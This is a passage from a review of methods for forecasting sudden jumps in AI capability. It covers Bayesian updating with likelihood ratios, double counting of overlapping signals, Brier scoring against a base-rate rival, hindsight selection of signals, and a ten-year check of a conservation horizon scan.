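They advise against treating any one indicator as a trip wire that automatically triggers a response. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, without any single one changing policy dramatically. (Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

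### A worked example

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster starts with a 5% chance of a break in the next quarter, so her odds are 5 ÷ 95, or about 0.053. She then sees three signals:

- A developer warns that its next model may cross a capability threshold. Such warnings come before 60% of breaks but also appear in 15% of quiet quarters, so the likelihood ratio is 4.
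- Researchers announce a milestone. This happens before 45% of breaks and in 15% of quiet quarters, for a ratio of 3.
- Politicians call an emergency hearing on AI, which has a ratio of only 1.2.

If the signals are independent, the forecaster can multiply the odds of a break by all three likelihood ratios. But the warning and the milestone may both come from the same unreleased model. A developer with a promising model tends to produce both, whether or not the model is far enough ahead of the trend to count as a break. Suppose that, once a warning has appeared, the milestone appears 60% of the time before a break and 50% of the time otherwise. The milestone then raises the odds by a factor of only 1.2.

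| After seeing | Odds if independent | Chance if independent | Odds if warning and milestone overlap | Chance if they overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signals yet | 0.053 | 5% | 0.053 | 5% |
| Threshold warning | 0.21 | 17% | 0.21 | 17% |
| Research milestone | 0.63 | 39% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Emergency hearing | 0.76 | 43% | 0.30 | 23% |

The overlap between the signals nearly halves the final forecast, although the forecaster has seen the same events. To combine signals correctly, she needs to know how informative each one is among cases where the earlier signals have appeared.

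A forecaster should also lower her estimate when no warning appears. If warnings come before 60% of breaks, the absence of a warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.85, or 0.47, which lowers a 5% forecast to about 2.4%. If she raises her estimate after each warning but never lowers it in quarters without one, she will expect too many breaks.

### How much do real signals overlap?

The conditional trees provide a rare check on overlap between signals. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters to consider all 16 combinations of four events: the shut-out from banking and other services, the pathogen finding, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. In the survey of separate events, the superforecasters' average answers implied that these events would multiply the risk of extinction by 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4 respectively. Multiplying those figures together would raise the risk about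 1,400 times, taking even a 0.25% risk far above 100%. When the superforecasters considered all four events together, they raised the risk only 10.7 times.

Overlap explains only part of the difference. The person who gave the hundredfold increase raised one of the averages, and two other people raised their general estimate of the risk between the surveys. Still, the result shows that multiplying separately collected ratings can make a forecast badly wrong.

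The three announcements of November 2026 had the same problem. Each added some information, but all relied heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so a forecaster who counted them as independent signals would have been far too confident.

Agreement among experts can mislead in a similar way. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and AI developers share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. One way to reduce double counting is to trace each signal back to its original source, give the strongest signal from each source its full weight, and discount the rest heavily, though the size of the discount remains a guess.

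### Why nobody can measure the ratios well

If a break has a 5% chance of happening each quarter, a forecaster will see one in five years on average, and has a 36% chance of seeing none. Over the same 20 quarters, a signal that appears in 15% of quiet quarters will produce about three false alarms.

Suppose she sees the expected result, with one break that followed the signal and three false alarms in the other 19 quarters. Using standard 95% intervals, one success in one trial is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 2.5%, and three false alarms in 19 quarters are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 3% to 40%. Crudely combining the extremes gives a likelihood ratio anywhere from 0.06 to almost 30, so the signal could be strong evidence that a break is coming, no evidence at all, or evidence against one.

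At the same rate, she would have to wait about a century to see 20 breaks. AI research will change so much in that time that the early cases may not help her predict the later ones.

The base rate is almost as hard to estimate. From 2024 to 2026 there were perhaps two accelerations and two jumps, but each jump may have been part of an acceleration. Counting them as two breaks in 12 quarters gives a rate of 17% per quarter, while spreading the same two breaks over seven years gives 7%. With a base rate of 17%, the three independent signals in the worked example would give a forecast of 74%, compared with 43% with a base rate of 5%.

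A forecaster could get more cases by studying smaller jumps, separate benchmarks or other technologies. But a signal that predicts a two-month jump in mathematics scores may not predict a six-month jump in overall capability. For now, most likelihood ratios have to come from judgement. It seems sensible to keep them fairly close to 1 and try several values.

### Scoring a forecast honestly

*Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) describes forecasting as defining a question with clear resolution criteria, making numerical forecasts, and then checking who was most accurate. For sudden jumps in AI capability, defining the question is the hardest step. The first reasoning models were two, six or 18 months ahead of trend, depending on which trend is used, so a forecaster who chooses the trend afterwards can make very different predictions look right.

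A forecaster might define a jump as a model scoring at least 7 points above a straight line through the previous two years' records on Epoch's index. She should save a copy of the index and decide in advance how to handle later revisions. She should also specify the period, such as the next quarter, and write down her signals and their likelihood ratios. An acceleration needs a separate question with a longer period, because nobody can confirm one from a single quarter.

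The definition of a capability jump should cover only models that a developer has released. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard but released a substantially different version. A test score can therefore jump without a matching improvement in the model people can use.

The next step is to choose a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports what she really believes. The Brier score is a common one:

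penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if a break happens and 0 if it doesn't. This table shows the average penalty for someone who believes the chance is 20%, assuming she is right:

| Forecast she reports | Brier penalty | Penalty equal to the size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A forecaster who believes a break has a 20% chance of happening will get her best expected Brier score by reporting 20%. If the penalty were the size of the error instead, she would do best by reporting 0%, which would discourage her from warning of rare events.

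A low penalty isn't impressive by itself, because someone who always says 0% will be right in most quarters. The forecaster should therefore compare her score with that of a rival who reports the base rate every time. In the worked example, the rival always says 5%, while she says 17% after a threshold warning and 2.4% when there is none. With three false alarms in five years, their average penalties would be:

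| What happened in 20 quarters | Base rate only | With the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| One break, after a warning | 0.0475 | 0.0391 |
| One break, without a warning | 0.0475 | 0.0526 |
| No break | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |

The forecaster beats her rival only if the single break follows a warning. In this example, the break would come without a warning 40% of the time, even if the warning's true likelihood ratio were 4. A five-year test could therefore easily reject a good signal, or approve a bad one that happened to appear just before the break.

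Forecasters can build a track record faster on questions that are settled often. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, but these would mainly test forecasts of ordinary progress.

### Choosing signals after the event

After a break has happened, it is easy to find a signal that seems to have predicted it, even if the signal is worthless. With 20 worthless signals, each present in a random 15% of quarters, an average of three will be present just before any given break, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will be.

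This is hindsight selection. A second break rules out most of the worthless signals, because they will be absent before it, but there is still a 37% chance that at least one of the 20 was present before both breaks. With only two or four known breaks in AI, a signal's perfect record is therefore weak evidence if the researcher searched through many signals to find it.

A researcher might look through papers, leaks, job moves, court documents and speeches, then remember only the few signals that seem to fit and not notice how many she rejected. Changing the time limit afterwards can also make a signal look better than it was. A warning that came eight months before a jump is a false alarm under a six-month limit, but counts as a success if someone later extends the limit to a year.

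The best protection is to publish the full list of signals before the period begins and score every one, including the failures. Choosing signals from one set of past breaks and testing them on another works well in fields with hundreds of cases, but AI has too few breaks to divide this way.

### A ten-year check from conservation

Horizon scanning is the organised search for developments that might become important. Its practitioners rarely go back to see how they did, but conservation researchers have done so. In 2009 a panel led by the biologist William Sutherland chose 15 little-known issues that might significantly affect the world's wildlife and ecosystems. He and his colleagues reviewed the list a decade later in *Ten Years On* (2019):

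| What had happened to the issue | Number |
|---|---|
| Widespread effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The successes included microplastic pollution and meat grown from cells. Of the 15 issues, 11 (73%) had at least moderate effects, a good result for topics that few people were discussing in 2009.

But some of the people who chose the issues also judged how important they had become. The figures don't include important issues that the panel missed, or show how a list chosen by a simpler method would have done. Ten years also gives an issue much more time to become important than a quarter does. A similar panel on AI might have named reasoning models or coding agents as subjects to watch without knowing which year they would matter. Sutherland's panel gave no probabilities or dates for its 15 issues, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for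 it.
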